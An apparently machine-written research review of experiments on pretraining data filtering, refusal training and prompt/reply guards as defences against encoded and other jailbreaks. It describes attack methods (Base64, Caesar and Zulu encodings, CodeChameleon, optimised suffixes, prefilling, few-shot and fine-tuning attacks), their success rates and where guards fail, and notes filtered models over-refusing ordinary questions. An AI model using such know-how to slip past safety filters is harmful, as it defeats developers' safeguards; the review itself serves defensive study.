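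The headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful capability. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points. The 33% comes from measuring both scores against the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost one third of the margin above chance, so the figure is correct, but it is imprecise because the margin was small to begin with. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. At the extremes of those ranges, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

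Another way to read the scores is to suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly. Its accuracy is then

k + (1 − k) / 4

Solving for k gives about 12% of the answers for Anthropic's unfiltered model and 8% for its filtered one. For the robust subset in *Deep Ignorance*, k is 24% without a filter and 12% or 13% with one. The two experiments used different questions, so these figures can't be used to rank their filters. But Anthropic's unfiltered model evidently knew little of the material, so its filter had little to remove.

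Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds for how suspicious a document had to look before they discarded it. The 33% figure is for one threshold, at which they found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology.

Their comparison of filters shows that a classifier can do well in tests and still fail to remove harmful knowledge. They built six classifiers and tested them on documents that language models had written to be clearly harmful or harmless. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model and tried Claude as a second check on it. With the second check, filtering slightly increased accuracy on the harmful questions instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic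 test documents. If so, a developer's claim to have an accurate filter is weak evidence of what its models know.

Chen and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they left for later work the question of how much knowledge fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt could restore. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of those experiments kept or discarded whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, because a document on a harmless subject can contain a few informative sentences on a sensitive one. They recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents.

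They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. To label training examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then also marked neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They trained a small classifier on these examples to label the full corpus.

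Rathi and Radford tested two ways of handling medical tokens. In *loss masking*, the model sees the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data and models trained on documents filtered in the usual way.

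They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for removal in the largest models. To calculate this, they measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated that an unfiltered model would do equally badly after less than one seven-thousandth as much pretraining. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. These figures show how little the filtered models learned about medicine from their training, not how hard it would be for an attacker to teach them.

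Rathi and Radford separately measured how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did, and compared the results with RMU, an "unlearning" method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, 3 times as many to undo loss masking, and 13 times as many to undo removal.

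The 1.5 figure is surprisingly low compared with *Deep Ignorance*, in which document filtering outlasted other safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and model sizes, and one tested how well models predicted text while the other tested how well they answered questions. Filtering does seem to have an advantage over unlearning, but its size depends heavily on the test.

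Other methods can match or exceed the durability of plain filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interleaved ordinary pretraining on a filtered corpus with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore that knowledge as with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers unwanted knowledge into a set of parameters that the developer can then delete. Restoring the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering.

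### Ignorance and refusal

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest chat models to refuse consumer health questions and answer other questions normally, then measured refusals on new questions of both kinds.

The models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Models trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did worst, as those models refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. So a knowledge filter can change how often a model refuses as well as what it knows, and whether refusals rise or fall depends on how the filter works.

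Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained with token removal only has to detect that a question contains words it has hardly been trained on. They found some support for this with a probe of the models' internals, which could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

If that explanation is right, the benefit might not carry over to encoded requests. In Base64, medical terms and everyday words both break into unfamiliar fragments, so unfamiliar tokens no longer indicate the subject. The model would have to decode the message before it could notice unfamiliar vocabulary. Alternatively, it might refuse all encoded text. Nobody has tested either possibility, and models this small probably can't read Base64.

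### Why spelling makes no difference to ignorance

Refusal training and input filters are meant to block access to hazardous knowledge, but they leave it in the model. In a post about their paper, O'Brien and colleagues call such safeguards fragile and cite the many known jailbreaks as evidence. Encoding a prompt is one way to bypass these safeguards, but it doesn't help if the model never learned the answer.

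A method that hides knowledge without removing it does not offer this protection. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker that the developer's software controls, and to refuse otherwise. The model also refuses if a user types the marker into a prompt. But the paper acknowledges that the knowledge remains and would be a risk if someone got past the marker. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods that label harmful training text without removing it.

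An attack success rate may not reflect the protection that comes from a model lacking hazardous knowledge. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in plain English and the same 100 in Base64, and the model complies with 2 of the plain English requests and 60 of the Base64 ones. Suppose also that the model knows 80% of the answers without filtering and 10% with a very thorough filter. The table shows the average results the tester would get with these invented numbers.

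| Result per 100 requests | Plain English | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model complies with, filtered or not | 2 | 60 |
| Useful answers from the unfiltered model | 1.6 | 48 |
| Useful answers from the filtered model | 0.2 | 6 |

The filter prevents seven eighths of the useful answers in both columns, but the encoding still makes the model 30 times as likely to comply. A judge that counts compliance would score the filtered and unfiltered models the same. Knowledge filtering can therefore make a model much safer against encoded requests without improving its robustness score on most published tests.

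A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still answer fluently, which makes attack success harder to measure. When Rathi and Radford asked a model trained with token removal how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count an equally wrong answer to a harmful request as a successful attack. The StrongREJECT rules might do so too, since they reward answers for being specific and convincing, not for being true. The human check in the bijection experiments would be more likely to reject the answer because it required factual correctness.

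Data filtering also protects only against requests about the filtered subject. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* would not protect against encoded requests for malware, or against requests that need no precise knowledge, such as those in the CipherChat tests for insults, which any model fluent in English can write. Those tests covered 11 categories of harm, so filtering one subject would affect only a small part of the score, even if the judge checked every fact.

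Knowledge filtering therefore explains the gaps between developers' models on encoded prompts poorly, because it would have to change how often models comply. The refusal experiment suggests that it can, but only for plain English on one subject. Document filtering, the more usual method, made the models worse at telling which questions to refuse. Knowledge filtering could more easily explain a gap on a test that requires correct answers on a filtered subject.

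### Larger models

All of these models are small by current standards, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped extending training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio set, to save money for the filtering runs. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open model with far more training, scored 64.6% on the robust subset, compared with 43.2% for their unfiltered model.

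Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, with filtered models falling further behind unfiltered ones on medical text. However, larger models were less resistant to fine-tuning. Relative to their pretraining compute, they needed fewer medical examples to recover, whether the developer had used filtering or unlearning. This resistance declined faster with model size for unlearning than for filtering.

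Neither trend necessarily continues in frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a handful supplied by a search tool. When they deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a modest increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it roughly ten times less effective than using it from the start.

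Developers of some biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already rely on data filtering as a safeguard. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier work had not tested how well filtering resists tampering or how that resistance changes with model size.

Multiple-choice scores become a weaker guide to risk as models improve. They measure whether a model can pick out a fact, but a capable assistant might cause harm by planning, troubleshooting or combining individually harmless facts. Rathi and Radford similarly point out that filters remove text about a subject because they can't directly identify the text that makes a model capable in it.

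A large model that lacks a fact may also be able to work it out. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about the subject, which gives a content guard much more to detect. This could be especially useful against encoded requests, because a guard that can't read the prompt might still read the reasoning, if the model writes it in plain language and the developer lets the guard see it.

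## Pretraining experiments that remove toxic or harmful text

Toxicity filtering could explain why some developers' models resist encoded prompts only if removing harmful text makes a model more likely to refuse. Several teams have run relevant experiments, using small models and requests in plain English. Models pretrained only on clean text were usually no safer after later training than models pretrained on some harmful text, and they were sometimes easier to attack.

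### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to clean pretraining data. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the web corpus C4 alone. They then trained more models from scratch on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up 5% to 25% of the data. The amount of C4 was the same for every model, so the total training text grew with the share of 4chan posts, from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

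The 4chan posts generally made the models more toxic but also better at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues fitted a probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. The difference was small, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, but the 4chan-trained model also had more heads with very accurate probes.

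The team steered the model by shifting the activations of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity as it generated text. The table compares steering with other treatments. The toxicity scores are for the models' continuations of test prompts and range from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

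| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
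| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering reduced its score by 33 points, compared with 5 for the clean model, and raised the loss of both models by 0.03. The last row, which covers preference training, is the most relevant to commercial models because developers use this kind of training to teach refusals. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan text rose above 10% to 15%.

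Li and colleagues explain the result by the way models store features. A model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other feature j

where v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another feature. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, they made some features rare in the training data. These began with high entanglement, which fell towards the level of the common features, about 0.8, as the team supplied more examples. (If the 12 directions were spread as evenly as possible, the value would be √(8/44), or 0.43.) A model that has seen little toxic text may likewise store toxicity on top of unrelated features, and steering against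 it would then disturb those too.

The loss figures only partly support this. Under medium and strong steering, the 4chan-trained model lost more fluency than the clean one, but its toxicity fell much further for the same loss of fluency. Medium steering raised the 4chan-trained model's loss to 2.85, and strong steering raised the clean model's to 2.88, but their toxicity scores were 8.2 and 19.8, respectively.

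### How strong the jailbreak result is

A model that writes less abuse won't necessarily refuse harmful requests, so Li and colleagues also ran a jailbreak test. They used an automated attack that searches for text to add to the end of a plain-English request, called a suffix, to make the model more likely to comply. On 200 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

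The 7.5-point gap between the steered models is the only sign here that toxic text helps against jailbreaks, and it could be chance. If one treats the two sets of 200 results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the clean model to 17 in favour of the other. Both models faced the same requests, so a comparison request by request might be more precise. On the other hand, the calculation ignores differences between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues found to be large in models of this size.

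Differences in fluency also complicate the comparison. Under strong steering, the 4chan-trained model had a loss of 3.23 on ordinary text, compared with 2.88 for the other model, so it was about 1.4 times as uncertain about each token (e raised to the power 0.35). It may have failed to produce harmful answers simply because it wrote worse. The team ran the attack only with strong steering or none, so the results don't show how the models compare at equal fluency. The experiment is good evidence that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove, but weak evidence about jailbreaks.

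### Training only on the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. In their main result, attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but filtering was only one part of the method that produced this drop. They also had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages (scores 1 to 3) to explain the risks, turn the worst pages (4 and 5) into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and write articles with moral lessons based on those conversations.

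The last part of the package was a tag inserted at random positions in harmful passages. The model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. When the model wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Maini and colleagues added the parts one at a time, and the table shows the attack success rate at each step.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
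|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With tags and the search procedure | about 8% |

Filtering alone raised the rate by 5 points, and every step that lowered it put harmful material back in an altered form. The conversations and moral lessons are similar to safety training, but done at an earlier stage. Timing mattered, since the rate was about 30% when the team added the tags only during instruction training. A developer could therefore make a model more robust through its pretraining data without getting any benefit from the filter. An outsider who knew only that the developer had filtered its corpus for safety would probably credit the filter by mistake.

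Maini and colleagues first gave each model instruction training that included refusals, and they report that all the models then answered almost no harmful requests. They measured the rates in the table after training the models further on school maths problems. Harmless training like this can weaken refusals, and the rates show how much it did. The test therefore measures how well refusals survive further training, not how well they withstand encoded prompts, which are used against a model that nobody has altered. The two are probably related, but the experiment doesn't measure the relationship.

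The full package also reduced compliance before any safety training. When given the start of a harmful text to complete, the standard base model complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

Maini and colleagues believe that the model trained only on safe text did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. The two models had almost the same average on standard tests (42.8% and 42.7%), so general weakness can't be the reason. But a 5-point gap could come from random variation between pretraining runs. The "original" corpus was also fairly clean, since much of it was web pages selected for their educational value. The experiment therefore compares mild filtering with strict filtering, and gives little evidence about training on a corpus full of abusive text.

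Members of the same group followed this up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three received the rewritten pages, refusals and other additions from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and saw only safe text until then. The fourth saw only safe text throughout.

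With ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the base models. Against optimised suffixes, the models that received the added safety data after 20% or 60% of training resisted better than both the model that never received it and the model that had it from the start, so more safety data did not always mean more robustness. These results are further evidence that safe text alone prepares a model poorly for refusing. They don't show that filtering does harm, because none of the four models trained on the original corpus.

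Sam and colleagues also fitted probes to the models' final layers. The earlier a model received the additions, the more cleanly a probe separated safe from harmful text. That agrees with the 4chan experiment, though better separation did not guarantee the best resistance to attack in either study.

### Attacks on the filtered models

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report their own attacks on two instruction-tuned *Safety Pretraining* models, one pretrained on a standard corpus and the other on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They tested the models on 250 harmful requests that were not used in developing the attacks. They scored the responses with GPT-4o, using a modified version of the StrongREJECT rubric that gave credit both for attempting to comply and for succeeding.

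Filtering made little difference when the attacker could train the model. After five passes of training on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant on average. They were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put examples of compliant answers in the prompt. Both kinds of model resisted a single optimised suffix and attacks on their activations fairly well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, was also effective on these models.

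The few-shot result is the most relevant to encoded prompts, because some encoded attacks also rely on examples. In the CipherChat tests, GPT-4 gave far fewer unsafe replies in ASCII when Yuan and colleagues removed the harmful examples from the prompt. If filtered models generally follow harmful examples more readily, filtering could make such attacks more successful. But this inference is based on one pair of models and examples in plain English, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that results from models this small apply to large ones.

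A model might follow the examples more readily because it was trained on a smaller amount of harmful text and so learned less that could offset their influence. Similarly, in the 4chan experiment, the model with toxic training data responded more strongly to a prompt for respectful text. Neither study tested why these effects occurred.

### When harmless text is enough

In experiments on web text, nobody can say exactly what counts as harmful or be sure that a filter has removed all of it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, avoided this problem by inventing a small world of drugs and their effects. A sentence can go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure") or from an effect to a drug that produces it, and the effect can be safe or unsafe. Only sentences that go from an unsafe effect to a drug count as harmful, because they answer the question of how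 to hurt someone. A sentence that goes from a drug to an unsafe effect is an ordinary warning about side effects.

They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text from this world, with various kinds of filtering, and then taught each model to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first word or so of the model's reply, and separately tested the models after harmless fine-tuning. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the correct answer.

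| Training text | Prefilling attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All sentences about unsafe effects removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

With the ordinary filter, nearly a third of the attacks still worked, even though no sentence in the training text answered a harmful question. The model combined the side-effect warnings in its training text with a skill it had learned from safe examples, which was how to reverse such statements. Removing the warnings as well stopped almost all the attacks, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

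Li, Tang and colleagues describe this as severe harm to the model's ability. Much of the harm may come directly from the removal, because some of the permitted questions are about side effects. If the three permitted types count equally, a model that could answer none of the side-effect questions but did as well as before on the others would score about 49%. The stricter filter may therefore have worked much like the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, removing the targeted facts and leaving other abilities mostly intact. The drawback is that people have good reasons to ask about side effects.

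This team proposes the "safety reflections" in the last row. After each stretch of training text, a classifier adds a short verdict on whether the text was safe. The model learns to write such verdicts on its own output and to stop when the verdict is "unsafe". With this addition, accuracy on permitted questions stayed at 75%.

The team also tested safety reflections on real text, in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. They added the reflections during pretraining, during later instruction training, during both, or during neither. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests where a judge found that the reply tended to comply.

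| Reflections added in | Optimised suffix, AdvBench | Optimised suffix, DirectHarm4 | Prefilling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 35.7% | 21.2% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 60.2% | 22.4% | 65.5% |
| Instruction training only | 7.4% | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 1.6% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Changing only the pretraining text gave no protection, and the model did much worse against one set of suffixes. Changing only the later training prevented most of the successful attacks, and adding the pretraining change helped further. Under the prefilling attack, instruction training accounts for about 47 points of the 57-point difference between the first and last rows. If filters work in a similar way, a developer's pretraining choices would affect robustness mainly through the safety training that follows, and models from two developers using the same corpus could still differ widely in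 robustness.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the released model from *Safety Pretraining*. It refused direct requests but remained vulnerable to the suffix and prefilling attacks. After training on harmful examples, the attack success rates of both SafeLM and a standard model rose above 75%. These results can't isolate the effect of the pretraining method, because SafeLM had six times as much pretraining text and different instruction training. They do show that a low attack success rate after harmless maths training doesn't guarantee a low rate under other attacks.

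### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues explain why their biology filter worked when filters for harmful text in general seemed not to. Maini and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues had both suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to comply, but not for precise scientific and technical facts. Such facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove them by finding those documents, whereas it can't remove everything from which a model might learn to be rude or obliging.

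The hypothesis implies that removing harmful text should leave most of a propensity in place, and the results are consistent with this. The model trained without 4chan posts still had a toxicity score of 41.4, compared with 49.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan posts. The *Safety Pretraining* model that had seen only the safest text lost its refusals at least as easily as the standard one, and the filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* appendix gained little protection.

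The hypothesis also implies that removing facts should prevent correct harmful answers, even if the model is willing to give them. The experiment with the invented drug world supports this, since the attacks worked while the model could still access the facts and failed once the facts were gone. But the ordinary filter in the same experiment removed every harmful sentence and still left the knowledge in the data, because harmless sentences contained it in another form. The hypothesis therefore needs a limit. Filtering can remove a fact only if the model can't work it out from the remaining text, and larger models can work out more.

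The hypothesis does not imply that filtering should make models less safe. That would also require models to learn to resist harm by seeing it, and the evidence for this is thinner. It consists mainly of a 5-point gap between two pretraining corpora, a 7.5-point gap that could be chance, and a weakness to few-shot attacks in one pair of small models. The 4chan-trained models were easier to detoxify, which is a much larger effect, but it concerns abusive language and not compliance with requests. For now, it is safer to conclude that removing harmful text does not increase refusals than that it reduces them.

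The medical filtering experiment by Rathi and Radford is harder to fit into this scheme because removing medical tokens filtered knowledge but also changed a propensity. After refusal training, the filtered models refused health questions roughly twice as often. Rathi and Radford contrast this result with the work on toxic text, where filtering made refusals harder to teach. Their models may have learned to refuse any question with unfamiliar medical vocabulary, but harmful requests often consist of common words, so a model trained without harmful text may not distinguish them from ordinary requests. This would also explain why filtering knowledge could help with refusals on technical subjects but not on threats or insults.

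The comparison between the two kinds of filter has other weaknesses. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the models filtered for harmful text had 1 to 1.7 billion. The biology tests mostly counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions, while the tests of the other models mostly counted compliance, which doesn't require knowledge. A fairer test, which none of these experiments ran, would apply both filters to copies of the same corpus, give the resulting models identical safety training, and score compliance and correctness separately.

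### Encoded requests and larger models

None of the attacks in these experiments encoded the request. The optimised suffixes look like gibberish, but the request before them is in plain English, so the model doesn't have to decode it. Prefilling and few-shot attacks also leave the request's wording unchanged. The results therefore bear on whether a model complies with a harmful request that needs no decoding. Encoding the request could change that, but nobody has measured how.

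Testing ciphers on these models would probably have told the researchers little, because even Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, could not decode Base64 or ROT13 in tests by Handa and colleagues. It did read the word-substitution cipher they invented, so a model a few times smaller might manage simple substitutions, misspellings or invisible characters. Researchers could use such changes to test, with fairly few resources, whether filtering affects how the *Safety Pretraining* models respond to obfuscated requests, provided that they also checked how well each model read harmless sentences written in the same way.

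That check would matter because a toxicity filter could also affect how well a model reads encoded text. McCoy and colleagues noted that ROT13 appears mostly in forums. A filter that discards forums for offensive language would also remove some ROT13, and possibly many of the altered spellings people use to get insults past moderators. The model might then resist obfuscated insults because it couldn't read them, and a tester might wrongly conclude that training on cleaner text had improved its behaviour.

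Model size is the other large uncertainty. Li, Tang and colleagues studied it most extensively, using models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Models trained on safety reflections in both pretraining and instruction training did better at every size, but those trained on them only in instruction training improved rapidly at recognising unsafe text as model size increased. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn this more easily from limited safety data. If so, the pretraining data would matter less for a frontier model than for the small models in these experiments.

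Real corpora also differ from each other less than the experimental ones do. Developers are unlikely to make 4chan posts a tenth of their training text, and a filter that removes everything with the slightest sign of harm would discard much history and medicine. Sam and colleagues point out that harmful examples remain even in web collections selected for educational content. If two developers both filter for toxicity, one more strictly than the other, their corpora would probably be much more alike than those of the clean model and the 4chan-trained one. Even those two models differed by only 2 percentage points under the suffix attack without steering.

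## Trials of defences added after pretraining

Developers can make a chatbot more resistant to encoded prompts without changing its pretraining data, for instance by screening prompts before they reach the model or by cutting off a harmful reply. Most trials of these defences compare the same model or guard with and without the added defence, so pretraining can't explain the difference. In several trials, the share of attacks blocked rises by more than 50 percentage points, which is as large as many of the gaps between developers' models.

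### Counting characters per token

The defence that needs the least computation uses only the average number of characters per token in a prompt. Encoded text has a lower average than plain English, so Zychlinski and Kainan flag any prompt that falls below a threshold. For GPT-4o's tokeniser, the threshold is 2.92. Their sample passage averages 4.8 in plain English and 2.1 in a Caesar cipher. A chatbot has to tokenise every prompt anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

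The filter distinguished plain English prompts from their encoded versions with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the encoding and the tokeniser. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. Perplexity, an older measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, did not clearly separate the two groups.

The accuracy figures also give a rough false-alarm rate. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for each of Base64, the Caesar cipher, leetspeak and binary. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the errors were the same plain prompts, wrongly flagged in every comparison. Half the texts in each comparison were plain, so a 0.4% overall error rate would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of plain prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an encoded attack, the filter would flag about 80 ordinary prompts for every attack it caught.

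Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms than this. Code is a likely source because its brackets, numbers and abbreviated names break into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan report no test on code. The filter also does not check for harm, so it would flag a programmer's ordinary Base64.

Chinese and Arabic defeat the basic version, because ordinary text in those scripts also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore run the text through a second tokeniser, from the older model GPT-2, and calculate

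(total length of the tokens when decoded one by one) / (length of the text)

GPT-2's tokeniser splits a Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character on its own. A three-character greeting becomes six tokens, so the ratio of decoded to original characters is at least 2. For English, encoded or not, the ratio is exactly 1. The filter can use this ratio to treat Chinese and English text differently. The ratio doesn't help with less common languages written in the Latin alphabet, which may also break into short tokens.

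A filter like this makes it harder to use decoding tests to find out why a product resists encoded prompts. A chatbot that blocks all encoded text will fail on harmless Base64 sentences, just like a model that never learned Base64. A tester who saw only the failures might attribute them to pretraining data filtering when a filter based on token counts had caused them.

### Decoding the prompt before judging it

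*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) added a step to Llama Guard 3 that decodes the prompt before the guard classifies it. Ordinary software first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, which the system translates into English. If the prompt is not in Zulu, the software tries the possible Caesar shifts and keeps a result that the detector recognises as English.

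They also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts of ten types, including Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, about 4 million here compared with the guard's 8 billion. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each guard blocked.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
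|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

The decoding step added about 38 milliseconds to a check that otherwise took 333, nearly all of it spent on the Caesar cipher.

To see how much each addition contributed, Yang and colleagues tested them separately on all ten types of jailbreak. They do not report false alarms directly, but combine them with the block rate in a single score:

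score = √(block rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

Solving for the false alarm rate gives the estimates in the last column, assuming the score was calculated using the published block rate.

| Version of the guard | Jailbreak prompts blocked | False alarms (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With extra training | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

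The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower block rate for the full system, 92.1%. Either way, decoding does not seem to have caused more false alarms on ordinary prompts, and the extra training accounts for almost all of the increase.

The result for extra training alone is some of the clearest evidence that encoded training examples can improve a guard after pretraining. A few hundred encoded or translated examples raised the share of Base64, Caesar and Zulu prompts that the guard blocked from 13% to at least 74% on average. This minimum follows from the trained guard's overall block rate of 92.3%. The ten types of jailbreak had equal shares of the test set, so the guard must have blocked at least 74% of these three types even if it blocked every prompt of the other seven.

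But the guard may have learned to block encoded text regardless of its content. In earlier tests, the general-purpose model behind Llama Guard 3 could barely decode Base64, and a few hundred examples are unlikely to have taught the guard to do so. Every jailbreak prompt used for training was labelled "unsafe", and the 2,000 harmless test prompts came from a set of ordinary instructions, so a guard that blocked all Base64 would have done just as well. Testing the actual guard on harmless encoded sentences would show whether it had learned to recognise harm or only the encoding.

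### Filters before and after the model

Most jailbreak studies attack a model on its own, but a commercial product may check both the prompt and the reply. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks on seven models with six filters. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

CodeChameleon, which presents an encrypted request as a programming task, is the closest of their attacks to an encoded prompt. Without any filter, it succeeded on 71% of the requests to GPT-4o. The next table shows how often each filter flagged the CodeChameleon prompt, the reply, or neither. The last column gives the false alarm rate on harmless plain-English requests.

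| Filter | Prompt flagged | Reply flagged | Neither flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
| GradSafe (checks prompts only) | 0% | – | 100% | 12% |
| o3, prompted to act as a filter | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

An attack on the whole system succeeds only if neither check flags it and the model gives a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues count every unflagged case as a "pass", even if the model refused, so the pass rate is an upper limit on success. CodeChameleon could have succeeded on at most 13% of requests with Llama Guard, down from 71%, and on at most 2% with o3. The same GPT-4o model was used in every row.

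Checking the reply accounted for most of the improvement for OpenAI's service and Llama Guard, the two filters that caught this attack less often at the prompt stage. A guard that can't decode the prompt may still detect a harmful answer if it is in plain English. Studies that test guards on prompts alone may therefore understate how much protection the same guards would give in a product.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. This claim is weaker than it sounds because PromptGuard flagged everything, including all the harmless requests. InjecGuard scored perfectly on the CodeChameleon prompts but caught only 47% of harmful requests in plain English, so it was probably reacting to the prompts' unusual form rather than their content.

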